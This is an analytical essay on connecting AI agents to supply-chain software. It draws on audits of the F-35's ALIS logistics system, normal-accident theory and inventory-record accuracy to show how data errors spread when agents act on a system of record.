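# Embedding AI Agents in Supply Chains: Lessons From the F-35's Logistics Software and Other System Failures

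## Sustainment software, AI agents and tight coupling

Sustainment is the military term for the maintenance, spare parts, repair, technical data and training that keep equipment working after purchase. It depends on records, because before a jet can fly, someone has to know which parts have worn out, where the replacements are, and whether a qualified person has approved the repair. Airlines, factories and retailers depend on similar records, and most large organisations keep them in logistics software. The F-35 fighter relies on such software for maintenance, parts and flight clearance. Its first system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), built by Lockheed Martin, became one of the best documented failures of logistics software.

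Companies and armed forces have begun to connect AI agents to software of this kind. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can take actions through software tools, such as placing an order, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. Most of what auditors and engineers have learned about failing logistics software comes from systems without such agents. Only some of those lessons carry over, and identifying them requires understanding how a supply chain works with and without the software.

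### One spare part, on paper and in a database

Suppose the steering pump on an Army truck begins to leak. In a unit that works on paper, a soldier finds the leak during a routine check, looks up the repair in a printed manual and writes the fault on a form. A supervisor inspects the truck and decides whether the unit can do the repair or must send the truck to a better-equipped workshop. A clerk copies the part number from the manual, checks the storeroom shelf, finds no pump and sends a request to a depot. Depot staff search their ledger and ship a pump if they have one. Otherwise, a buyer orders one from a manufacturer. When the pump arrives, the clerk signs for it, a mechanic fits it, the supervisor checks the work, and the old pump goes to a repair shop or to scrap. By then, staff have recorded the pump in the truck's maintenance file, the storeroom's ledger, the depot's ledger and the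 buyer's contract file, and an entry in one does not change the others.

Much of this survives. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes soldiers who start the week in the motor pool leafing through bulky, often grimy manuals, more than a decade after the Army began trying to digitise its routine maintenance checks.

An integrated system replaces the four files with one database. The mechanic enters the fault once. The software then marks the truck as unavailable, finds the pump by its stock number and reserves one from the nearest storeroom whose records show it in stock. When the clerk issues the pump, the recorded stock falls by one. If that takes the stock below a preset level, the software drafts a purchase order and the accounts office sees the cost. The supervisor still approves the repair, but on a screen.

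Logisticians call such a database the system of record, because the organisation treats its entries as the official account of stock, parts or transactions. US Army supply clerks order parts through theirs, the Global Combat Support System-Army. If a pump is on the shelf but not in the database, it is ignored when parts are ordered, and if the database lists a pump that nobody can find, the entry blocks a new order until someone corrects it. A clerk would find either error by checking the shelf.

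### What integration buys and what it costs

Staff at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys, stores and distributes supplies for the US armed forces, had to open several systems and compare screens to find out what its warehouses held. Goulait (2026) reports in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* that an early project of the agency's new transformation centre is a single view of every warehouse, down to the rack and the bin. Microsoft made the same change earlier. Its supply chain staff worked from spreadsheets and could see little of each other's data until 2018, when the company merged more than 30 systems into one data store, according to Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0*.

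Integration also saves labour. In *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, complains that analysts spend much of their time collecting data from separate sources instead of using it. The U.S. Army's *Sustainment vision becoming an operational reality* reports that an app called ParaLine cut the time an armoured brigade needed for equipment inventories by 80% in a test.

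The third attraction is speed, and retail is the clearest example because food spoils. Walmart (2025) describes a system called Self-Healing Inventory that detects surplus stock and automatically sends it to the stores that need it most. The company says the system has saved more than $55 million. Rerouting goods this way requires a single reliable record of what each store holds.

The transition is slow and disruptive. Roberts cites the agency's replacement of its enterprise resource planning system (the integrated software that handles stock, purchasing and accounts), where the technical changes were the smaller part of the work. The agency had customised the code in the past, but this time it had to redesign its own procedures to fit standard software without stopping daily business. It also had to coordinate with contractors and NATO partners to avoid breaking arrangements that already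 worked.

A less visible drawback is the loss of slack. Keeping four separate ledgers is wasteful, but a clerk who compares two of them may notice that they disagree. When every office reads the same figure, an error misleads all of them at once. When a paper request sat in a tray for days, the person handling it had time to call and ask whether the unit really wanted four hundred pumps.

### What an AI agent changes

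Organisations use agents with three degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent recommends an action, such as ordering forty pumps, and a planner decides whether to take it. At the next, the agent fills in the order and a person releases it. At the highest, the agent places the order itself, and people can review it only afterwards. One agent may have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks, answering questions about stock, drafting purchase orders for a buyer's signature and rescheduling deliveries by itself.

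Software that acts alone is much older than language models. The reorder level in the pump example is a simple case, and organisations have since automated a good deal of clerical work in a similar way. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes how staff at the Defense Logistics Agency's weapons branch build "bots" for this kind of work. They interview the people who do a task, map every step, write the software and test it under normal and faulty conditions. Across 20 uses, the bots have processed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or roughly 14 minutes a record. Marcus Miller, one of the builders, stresses that a process must be well defined, and people must follow it consistently, before anyone can automate it.

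Language models loosen that precondition, chiefly because they can read free text. If a supplier confirms an order by e-mail and puts the delivery date in an attachment, a rule-based bot fails as soon as the layout changes. By June 2025 the American freight company C.H. Robinson, whose customers often send shipping requests by e-mail, was using more than 30 agents for tasks that its strategy chief said "had defied automation for decades".

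An agent can also bridge systems that nobody ever connected. Engineers usually link two databases through a project in which they agree on formats and document the result. An agent with access to both can look something up in one and enter it in the other. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Use AI to Boost Efficiency, Cybersecurity Under White House Mandates* reports that the Defense Logistics Agency is using agents to draw on roughly 24 systems for its customer-service chatbots. Google Cloud's *Danfoss and Go Autonomous* describes how Danfoss, a Danish engineering company, automated the handling of e-mailed orders and brought work that had been spread over as many as five systems into one interface. When an agent links systems without such a project, the link may be undocumented and nobody may be responsible for it.

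The remaining difference between a rule-based bot and a language model is the hardest to design around. The bot gives the same output for the same input until someone edits its rules. A language model usually samples each piece of its output from a range of likely continuations, so two runs on the same e-mail may end in different actions. One successful test therefore proves less about a language model than about a bot.

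Designers can limit how much a system's output varies. The Army's maintenance assistant, which answers soldiers' questions about repairs, began as a language model paired with a manual. Colonel Cory Armstead, a senior officer on the project, told Lawrence that this produced many hallucinations, or fabricated answers. After several rounds of changes, the developers restricted the model to navigating the digitised manuals and pulling passages directly from them, which reduced the fabrications.

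### Accidents that come from the structure

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow worried about faster links and undocumented links. His book *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) identifies two properties that make a system prone to disaster, complex interactions and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactions as complex when parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. It defines coupling as tight when the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly alters the others.

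Perrow starts from the fact that small things fail all the time. In a complex system, two or three small failures can combine in a way that no designer considered. If the system is also tightly coupled, the combination spreads before the operators have worked out what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare and the staff are competent. Adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because every safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

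He also saw a dilemma for management. Tight coupling calls for central authority and strict adherence to procedure, since there is no time to improvise, but complexity calls for giving people on the spot the freedom to respond to what they find.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers replied with counter-examples, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and fire-fighting teams, and found groups that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They credited leaders who ranked safety alongside performance, a habit of learning from near misses, and redundancy, meaning spare equipment and people who check one another. They also credited constant training, because staff who share the same drilled habits can use their own judgement without abandoning central discipline, which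 is an answer to Perrow's dilemma. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to Perrow in *Human Relations*, records that he still considered such accidents inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

Dulac and colleagues criticize both camps, and their criticism is the most useful part of the debate for logistics. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. So the high-reliability cases were never the tightly coupled, complex systems Perrow had in mind. They also fault Perrow for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also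 simplify a system, separate its parts or install interlocks that block a dangerous step.

Perrow's best-known cases were plants, aircraft and ships, and a late steering pump seldom kills anyone, so his theory applies to supply chains by analogy, though a fairly close one. The paper-based supply chain was loosely coupled, with stock on the shelf and days of delay between steps. Integration tightens the coupling. An agent that acts alone removes the remaining human pause, and if it also joins previously separate systems, it adds complexity. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, acknowledge such risks, although Metzger works for SAP, which sells this kind of software. They warn that a badly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that companies with similar data and logic could all rush to the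 same suppliers at once. This would feed the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain.

### Agents in use in late 2026

In a 2026 survey of logistics executives by the consultancy BCG, 97% called AI a strategic priority, but only 13% could point to a measurable financial effect (Blake, 2026, *Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow*). Gieger and Metzger observe that most supply chains still rely on fragmented systems and on people who pass work to one another. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that yearly spending on supply chain software with agent features will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030.

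Microsoft runs more than 25 agents and AI applications in its own supply chain and aimed for over 100 by the end of 2026. The best-documented ones mostly give advice. CargoPilot, for example, compares routes, transport modes, costs and carbon emissions and recommends a shipment. Among the customers Microsoft lists, the energy company Uniper comes closest to the middle degree. Its workflow handles both the approvals for materials and services and the resulting actions in its SAP software.

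Lemvigh-Müller, Denmark's largest wholesaler of steel and technical equipment, has gone further on one narrow task. It receives order confirmations from thousands of suppliers as e-mails and PDF files. According to SAP, one agent sorts the messages and another extracts prices, quantities and delivery details. The workflow then compares the confirmations and acts on them. SAP's *Lemvigh-Müller* (2026) reports that over 90% are processed without any employee involvement. The agents act alone on those confirmations, but only in response to orders the company has already placed.

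C.H. Robinson makes the broadest claim, saying that hundreds of its agents autonomously carry out millions of shipping tasks. Two of them handle missed pickups, where a truck did not collect its freight. The company says that together they can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at the same time, which is too many for a person to approve each one. It also reports that, among truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026, those with AI-handled orders and appointments reached the market 11% faster on average. This is an association, and if the agents received the simpler shipments, some of the gap would have appeared without them.

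Well-documented military uses are more cautious. The Army's AI-Assisted Maintenance tool covers between 200 and 250 technical manuals out of thousands, and about 4,000 users have sent in comments. It advises soldiers, who query it and document faults in it. Supervisors then vet the faults, and clerks order the parts through the Army's existing system of record. The developers have also moved the tool onto Vantage, the Army's data platform, which the lead developer said opens up further data stores and more automation (Chmielewski, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26*).

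*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the agency's chief information officer, Roberts, counted nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" already running autonomously in September. But the bots the agency described in March were rule-based, and in August the head of its transformation centre still spoke of background agents that flag problems as a next step. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Roberts told a logistics conference in February that AI should be "a decision enabler, not a decision maker". Some of the 200 may well be language-model agents that act alone, but it is unclear from the public descriptions how many are.

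## How the F-35's logistics system failed its users

Lockheed Martin began work on ALIS in 2002, a year after the F-35 programme started. ALIS was supposed to support almost everything a squadron does to keep its jets flying, whereas earlier military logistics systems were simpler and covered fewer tasks. According to FlightGlobal, the software was meant to track each aircraft's health automatically, recommend maintenance and order replacement parts. Pilots also use it to plan and debrief missions, and mechanics use it to look up technical data and follow repairs step by step (Insinna, 2019, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*). The US Defense Department expected squadrons to fly more often, lose fewer missions to breakdowns, and take less equipment and fewer people on deployment.

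The most detailed account of how this turned out is *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The report describes more than 65 applications running on a chain of servers. During a flight, a portable memory device that F-35 crews call the "brick" collects mission and maintenance data. Squadron staff then load the data into a server at the base, which passes it to a national server and then to a single central unit that Lockheed Martin owns. Mechanics work from rugged laptops.

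The version of ALIS that the programme needed to finish its development tests was due in 2010 but arrived in September 2018. An early estimate put the system's cost at about $17 billion, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the programme office could not tell GAO how much it had spent.

### From a missing record to a grounded jet

Certain F-35 parts, such as wheel, seat and window assemblies, come with an Electronic Equipment Logbook, a record of the part's history and the number of hours left before the part must be replaced. The record matters for safety because a mechanic cannot tell how many hours a seat has left by looking at it.

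Under F-35 policy, a jet may fly only if it is electronically "complete", meaning that ALIS holds a correct record of every installed part that is supposed to have one. If even one record is missing, corrupt or wrong, ALIS signals that the jet should stay on the ground. It gives the same signal for a worn-out part as for a sound part whose record is lost.

If a wheel assembly arrives at a base without its record, supply staff are supposed to set it aside in the logistics system so that nobody uses it, then follow a seven-step procedure to find or repair the record. If that fails, they send Lockheed Martin an "action request", a formal report of a problem, and wait. Meanwhile the squadron may have a jet that needs a wheel. Even if a mechanic fits the new one correctly, ALIS still signals that the jet should not fly. The squadron's leaders must then either keep the jet on the ground until someone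 fixes the record or accept the risk and fly it.

The Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019) describes the procedure for missing records and explains where the bad records came from. Lockheed Martin caused some by not creating a record, not sending it with the part, or entering the wrong information. Military staff caused others by skipping steps when they removed a part, installed it or transferred it to another unit.

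The contract required Lockheed Martin to deliver parts with their records, and the company often did not. At Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 (81%) had no usable record. At Hill Air Force Base in Utah, 59 of the 74 delivered in the second half of September 2018 (80%) had none. The share was lower at the Marine Corps base at Beaufort, South Carolina, where 58 of the 132 delivered in September 2017 (44%) had none.

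With deliveries like these, squadrons could not both follow the rule and fly their training missions. In August 2017 and February 2018, the maintenance commanders at Luke and Hill wrote local policies that let designated staff use their professional judgement to clear jets with such parts installed. In October 2018 the Joint Program Office, which manages the F-35 for the US services and partner countries, issued a memorandum allowing this everywhere, contradicting its own 2013 instruction. Programme officials told the Inspector General that by then more than half the fleet was flying with such parts on any given day.

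### Why small error rates ground many jets

Under the rule, even a small error rate grounds many jets. As an illustration, suppose a jet has 1,000 tracked parts, and each part's record has the same probability *p* of being correct, independently of the others. The jet counts as complete only if all 1,000 records are correct, which has probability *p*¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Records that are correct | Bad records per jet, on average | Jets that are complete |
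|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Here, even a database that is 99.9% correct leaves nearly two-thirds of the fleet with at least one data error, so only about seven jets in a squadron of 20 would be clear to fly. To clear 90% of jets, the programme would have to remove nine out of every ten remaining errors.

The programme could also reach about a 90% chance that every record able to ground a jet is correct by keeping its 99.9% accuracy and letting only 100 of the 1,000 records ground a jet, for instance those of parts with a strict safety limit. In this example, cutting the list of records that can ground a jet to a tenth does as much as cutting the error rate to a tenth, and it is probably cheaper. Errors in the other 900 records would still need correcting, but on a schedule, while the jets keep flying.

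Real errors are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. On 16 July 2018, the staff of one unit at Luke told the Inspector General that 20 of their 22 jets had parts with record problems, 172 problems in all. If those problems had been spread at random, only about one jet in 2,500 would have had none, yet two of the 22 had none. Errors seem to cluster, perhaps because one bad delivery or careless transfer affects several parts of the same aircraft. Clustering leaves more jets with complete records than the formula predicts, so the table is somewhat too pessimistic. But this made little practical difference to the unit at Luke, where 91% of the jets had at least one part with a record problem.

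### What users told the auditors

GAO's auditors visited five of the ten US sites that had F-35s, chosen to include the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps, and to cover operational, training and test units. They also collected written information from users at all ten. Most of the findings are therefore what pilots, mechanics, supply staff and contractors reported, and many of the numbers are their estimates. The five sites were not a random sample, but the Inspector General's staff counted actual deliveries, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester examined the software, and both found the same kinds of fault.

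Users at all five sites said that ALIS processed data faster than it had five years earlier and that moving between screens was quicker. They also listed seven serious problems. When GAO's Diana Maurer testified to Congress a few months later, she concentrated on one of them, inaccurate and missing data, which GAO had first reported in 2016 (Maurer, 2020, *F-35 Sustainment*).

Over six months of 2019, users at one site reported between 0 and 400 record problems a week, a range that makes staffing difficult. Squadron leaders there commonly let jets fly with more than 20 bad records. If a jet had 1,000 tracked parts, 20 bad records would mean that 98% of its records were correct. At that rate, almost no jet would have a fully correct set of records, and a squadron that waited for one would almost never fly.

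At all five sites, staff were keeping their own records outside ALIS, often in spreadsheets, to track inspection deadlines and aircraft performance data that ALIS was supposed to capture automatically. One site estimated that this took between 5,000 and 10,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly three to five full-time people. The squadrons had in effect gone back to the separate ledgers of the paper system, which gave them a way to catch errors in ALIS. But users saw a risk that somebody could overlook a critical item in a spreadsheet that no software checks.

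According to FedScoop, the tester reported for fiscal 2018 that users generally lacked confidence in ALIS and kept separate databases to track how much life their parts had left. Lockheed Martin did not use ALIS to track new jets on its own production floor until March 2018, Air Force Times reported. The tester linked this to users' lack of confidence, since contractors who do not depend on a system do not always enter data correctly or in a standard way. In May 2018 a mechanic at Beaufort told Defense News that ALIS sometimes gave delivery times of several years for certain parts, and that mechanics then had to telephone to ask whether anyone could speed up delivery.

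#### Heavy equipment and borrowed experts

The hardware made deployment difficult. A squadron's server is moved in transport cases that weigh up to 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) each and need two people to lift. On a ship it usually takes up its own room, with special power and climate control. Squadrons sometimes left the server at home and relied on an internet link, which could be slow or absent at the forward base. All five sites had managed to deploy with ALIS, but GAO concluded that the preparation limited the services' ability to deploy at short notice. At one site, for example, Lockheed Martin preferred to match every spare part with its file before a deployment, which took a lot of time and planning.

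ALIS was meant to reduce the number of support staff but increased it. Users at one Air Force site said that about eight contractor employees looked after each squadron server and that eight were not enough. Another site had 20 full-time "ALIS expeditors", who tracked problems and pressed the contractor to solve them. The Marine Corps had planned to run the system with its own personnel, but users at one of its sites said that it could not train and keep enough specialists, so it brought in more contractors. Users at another site worried that contractors might not be able to follow them into combat.

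#### The same problem, solved again and again

When a squadron could not solve a problem, it sent an action request to Lockheed Martin and waited, sometimes for months. Users could not search other squadrons' requests, so a mechanic in Arizona had no way of finding out whether the company had already fixed the same fault in California. Each squadron filed its own request, and the government paid a fee for each. Between December 2015 and June 2018, military staff filed more than 15,000 requests about missing or faulty part records alone.

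The system's main selling point was shared data, but one company held this information and the design did not let the people who needed it look it up. Lockheed Martin, which received the fees, had no obvious financial reason to change that.

The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the Pentagon, estimated that each faulty record cost $7,000 to $11,000 in military staff time, and that the total since 2015 was up to $303 million. It reached the total by multiplying Lockheed Martin's count of problems by its own average cost, so the figure depends heavily on that average and is best read as an upper limit. The costs it traced to named jobs were much smaller, at $1.3 million for 27 people at three bases whom commanders had moved to this work.

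### Alerts that crews learn to ignore

ALIS sometimes gave conflicting answers about whether a jet could fly missions. One application, Squadron Health Management, marked a jet as unable to fly them whenever certain fault codes appeared. Another, the Customer Maintenance Management System, checked the same jet against a list of functions that its missions require and showed it as fit. Users had to decide which to believe. The programme had known about the conflict since 2012, and several software updates had not removed it. A 2017 Air Force review cited by GAO found that a likely reason was that the applications inside ALIS had separate and sometimes conflicting databases.

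People who regularly see wrong warnings stop acting on them. Users told GAO that a squadron accustomed to dismissing alerts about bad records might dismiss an alert about a real fault. As a hypothetical example, suppose a squadron gets 200 alerts in a week, one of which concerns an unsafe part, and the staff have time to investigate 20. If they chose at random, they would have a one in ten chance of finding the unsafe part. Mechanics do better than chance because they know which parts matter, and GAO found that commanders' willingness to fly with bad records varied with the type of part. But the software in this example doesn't help them choose which alerts to investigate. GAO described the dismissal of real alerts as a risk and cited no accident that resulted from it.

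The Inspector General found that on 2 July 2018, Luke Air Force Base had a jet flying with a seat survival kit that had no usable record. The kit is a critical safety part that staff must retire before it passes its limit. Because ALIS could not count the kit's hours, staff counted them on a whiteboard. If someone had written down the wrong number or wiped the board, the jet could have flown with an expired kit, and ALIS could not have warned the staff.

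The strict rule had a sensible basis, since grounding a jet is the cautious response when a record is missing and nobody can be certain how much life the part has left. But the rule demanded the same caution for every tracked part. Squadrons could not practically obey it every time, so they routinely overrode it, for survival kits as well as wheels. One commander told GAO that he normally made his mechanics fix the data before a flight, but that in wartime his squadron would fly without doing so. The rule has limited value for a combat aircraft if its users expect to abandon it in a war.

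### How much readiness ALIS cost

The usual measure of a military fleet's health is the mission capable rate, the share of time that an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions. The full mission capable rate is the share of time that it can fly all of them. In fiscal 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), the F-35 fleet's mission capable rate was 59.5%, against a minimum target of 75%. Its full mission capable rate was 31.6%, against a target of 60%. Users at all five sites that GAO visited said that ALIS was partly to blame, but none could say by how much.

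Two bases had tried to measure how many flight hours they lost because of ALIS. One attributed 16,221 lost hours to it in fiscal 2019, or 2% of possible flight hours, the equivalent of nearly two jets standing idle all year. The other put the loss at 0.5% in fiscal 2018. GAO found no other base that tracked lost hours this way, but its audit also includes a much higher figure from one location, where jets sat on the ground for 9,262 hours, or 9% of possible flight hours, while staff waited for answers to ALIS-related action requests, mostly about part records. If "possible hours" means all the hours in a year, that location had only about a dozen jets, so a few requests that took a long time to resolve could have raised the percentage considerably.

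The 2% and 0.5% figures exclude the time staff spent waiting for action requests, which the 9% figure measures. They also exclude the labour spent on workarounds, because a jet that flies after six hours of data repair counts as available. The largest omission is probably the jets that flew against the software's signal. On that July day at Luke, the unit reported all 20 jets with bad records as available for at least one mission. If its staff had applied the rule as written, they could have reported at most two of 22 jets as available. The official figure is low in large part because commanders were willing to overrule the software, and a base with stricter commanders would have reported a larger loss from the same records.

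Even 2% could be too high. A jet with a missing file may also be waiting for a pump, so fixing the file would not get it into the air. The two bases may have attributed all of that time to ALIS, but GAO's audit does not show how they treated such cases.

The programme had no fleet-wide figures for the time lost to ALIS because it recorded groundings caused by the software as either supply or maintenance problems. GAO concluded that this hid the software's effect. The Air Force apparently thought the effect was considerable, since it listed ALIS problems among its top five causes of lost availability, according to Air Force Times. However, a cause could rank in the top five and still be small if the largest causes accounted for most of the loss.

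In fiscal 2019, the F-35 fleet was unable to fly any mission 40.5% of the time. If that average held at each base, a loss of 2% would be about a twentieth of the total, and a loss of 9% a little over a fifth. Most of the lost time would therefore have had other causes, even at the worst-hit location. GAO had already concluded in April 2019 that the main cause was a shortage of spare parts.

#### The decline since 2021

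Readiness has since become much worse. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026), the US fleet's mission capable rate fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, and its full mission capable rate fell from 38% to 25%. Over the same years, the fleet grew from about 450 jets to more than 800.

In 2024 the Joint Program Office reviewed the reasons for its poor results, and it listed six:

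- The supply system had too few spare parts, partly because planners had underestimated how many the full fleet would need.
- The maintenance programme kept jets on the ground longer than necessary, for example by scheduling inspections one after another when mechanics could do them together.
- Industry could not make or repair enough of certain parts, such as the canopy.
- Continuous development had left several versions of the jet in service, each with its own parts and procedures.
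- The programme's international structure, with nearly 100 rules for sharing costs, made changes slow.
- The programme had not provided enough equipment, data or staff to deal with corrosion.

The office traced these problems to years of spending on new jets at the expense of supporting them. It did not list ALIS among the problems. ALIS also cannot easily explain the decline of 23 percentage points, because it would have had to get much worse after 2021, and GAO's 2026 report contains no sign of that.

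Software delays were among the reasons for the drop in 2025, but they seem to have been in the aircraft's own systems, not its logistics software. Air Force officials told GAO that the programme had accepted new jets that could not fly missions because of these delays. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief tester found the same problem with Technical Refresh 3, a hardware and software upgrade to the jet.

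The scale of the parts shortage is clearest in Lockheed Martin's current contract, which includes a measure of the share of time that jets cannot perform all their missions for lack of spare parts. The contract pays the company fees for reaching thresholds between 38% and 24%, and the programme office plans to reach 24% by 2028. Even that target is far higher than any base's estimate for ALIS, though the measures differ, since a jet that lacks a part may still be able to fly some missions.

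Evidence from combat is consistent with this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* quotes Douglas Birkey, head of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, who credits the F-35's good performance in Operation Epic Fury in 2026 to a full supply of spare parts, experienced mechanics and priority over other jets. He does not mention a change in the logistics software. The magazine reports that overall readiness could slip further in 2026 because the parts and attention came at the expense of the rest of the fleet.

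#### What can fairly be blamed on the software

Two of the causes that count as "supply" or "maintenance" lead back to ALIS, at least in part. A squadron cannot use a wheel that sits in a storeroom without its record. When four out of five deliveries at Luke and Hill came without usable records, some of what the programme coded as parts shortages must have been caused by missing or unusable records, though nobody has measured how much. The programme took the issue seriously enough to use the share of parts that arrived with proper records as one of the measures for Lockheed Martin's incentive fees between 2020 and 2023.

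Programme officials told GAO that mechanics would wait until a part ran out before ordering more, when they could have used existing data to predict the need. ALIS was originally meant to make such predictions, among other things, but never did. A working system might have prevented some of the shortages of the 2020s, and the estimates of lost hours do not include that missed benefit. Better forecasts would not have increased factory capacity, though, or made up for the money that the services chose to spend on new jets.

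ALIS most likely caused the direct loss of a few per cent of possible flying hours at a typical base, and more at the worst bases. That makes it a secondary cause of the fleet's low readiness, well behind spare parts and repair capacity, and there is no good evidence that it caused the decline after 2021. Better numbers may come as the programme gradually replaces ALIS with a successor called ODIN. By April 2026 the Defense Department had shown GAO that it now has a process for measuring how ODIN affects mission capable rates.

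The software caused a much larger share of the extra work. It made mechanics keep duplicate records, wait months for answers that already existed and routinely overrule warnings. But the software was not solely to blame. Lockheed Martin shipped parts without the records it had promised, the Joint Program Office kept accepting them for years, and the rule that one bad record should ground a jet was a policy that people could have changed.

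## Checking the records an agent will act on

When ALIS was wrong about a wheel, a mechanic could still inspect it. An AI agent that orders spare parts usually has only the system of record to go by, so it treats wrong entries the same as right ones. Before an organisation lets an agent act, its staff need to find out how often the records match the stock on the shelves and how far off they are when they don't. They also need to decide how much error the agent's task can tolerate, which for ordering they can mostly calculate.

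### One wrong stock figure

Suppose a depot issues 4 filters a day and its supplier takes 10 days to deliver, so the depot uses 40 filters while it waits. Its planners add a safety stock of 10 and instruct the agent to reorder when the recorded stock falls to 50. The record lists 60 filters but the shelf holds 30, perhaps because someone recorded a delivery twice.

| Day | Recorded stock | Filters on the shelf | What happens |
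|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | Nothing, since 60 is above the reorder point |
| 2.5 | 50 | 20 | The agent places an order |
| 7.5 | 30 | 0 | The shelf is empty |
| 12.5 | 30 | 0 | The new filters arrive |

The depot has nothing to issue for five days and cannot fill demand for 20 filters, although the agent followed its rule. If a clerk had counted the shelf on day 0, the agent would have ordered at once, the filters would have arrived on day 10, and the depot would have been only 10 short. The count would have come too late to prevent that remaining shortage, because the real stock had fallen to 50 five days earlier and nobody knew.

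If the record overstates the stock by *e* units, the shelf holds 50 − *e* when the agent orders. The depot needs 40 to last until delivery, so it runs short by 40 − (50 − *e*), or *e* − 10. The safety stock absorbs an error of up to 10 units, and each unit of error beyond that causes one missed issue. The safety stock is therefore a reasonable measure of how much error to tolerate in an item's record.

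The delivery adds the same amount to the record and the shelf, so the gap of 30 remains and the depot runs short in every later cycle until someone counts the filters. If the gap is more than 50, the shelf empties while the record is still above the reorder point. The record then stops falling because there are no filters left to take, so the agent never orders again.

Agents that forecast demand add another error. On day 12.5, an agent looking back over the previous ten days would see that the depot had issued 20 filters and estimate demand at 2 a day, half the true figure. It might then lower the reorder point to match.

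Software can catch some of these cases by flagging any item that has recorded stock but has stopped moving. This works for a filter that is normally withdrawn four times a day. It doesn't work for a cockpit canopy that a base replaces once a year, because months without a withdrawal are normal, so only a physical count can confirm the record.

Wrong stock figures are common. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% did not match the actual stock. Many such errors would be too small to mislead an ordering agent, so the size of the errors matters as well as their frequency.

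### The Pentagon's records of F-35 parts

The countries that fly the F-35 mostly do not own their spare parts. They buy access to a shared pool that the US Defense Department owns and two contractors, Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, manage. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, puts the programme's stock at about 26 million parts worth about $31 billion, at more than 700 sites worldwide. GAO concluded that the official property records of these parts are out of date, inaccurate and incomplete. The programme did not choose an official property system for keeping them until October 2017, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*.

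The two contractors, the individual sites and the Defense Department each keep their own records of the same parts. D'Urso (2026), in *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts*, identifies the failure to reconcile these records as one of the main problems. The contractors' systems do not feed directly into the government's. As Duncan (2026) explains in *F-35 Spare Parts*, the Joint Program Office relies on files that the contractors send every quarter, so some entries are more than three months old. In three months, the depot in the example would have issued about 360 filters, seven times its reorder point.

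As of March 2026, the property system had no entry for about 17,000 parts in maintenance or repair, worth about $1.3 billion. Officials told the auditors that the value could be as high as $2.5 billion. The parts are not necessarily lost. According to a GAO spokesperson cited in *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (Cook, 2026), they may be waiting for repair or travelling to a workshop. The contractors typically had separate records of them, but GAO warned that those may also be wrong.

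The 17,000 parts make up less than 0.1% of the 26 million, but about 4% of the total value. They are worth about $76,000 each on average, compared with roughly $1,200 across the whole stock. They would barely affect an accuracy measure that counted every bolt and engine component equally. Yet they are the parts most likely to matter to a purchasing agent, which could order expensive replacements for items already due back from repair.

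Losses cause the opposite error, since the records may still list parts that no longer exist. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023), an earlier report with the same main title, found that one contractor had lost, damaged or destroyed more than a million spare parts worth over $85 million since May 2018. The Joint Program Office had reviewed less than 2% of them. The parts averaged about $85 each, so most were probably small items, but they included 34 actuator doors worth over $3.2 million. The contractor had not told the programme office about more than 900,000 of the losses, in part because the organisations involved could not agree on whether the pool legally counted as government-furnished property. If it did not, the contractor had no duty to enter the losses in the government's tracking system.

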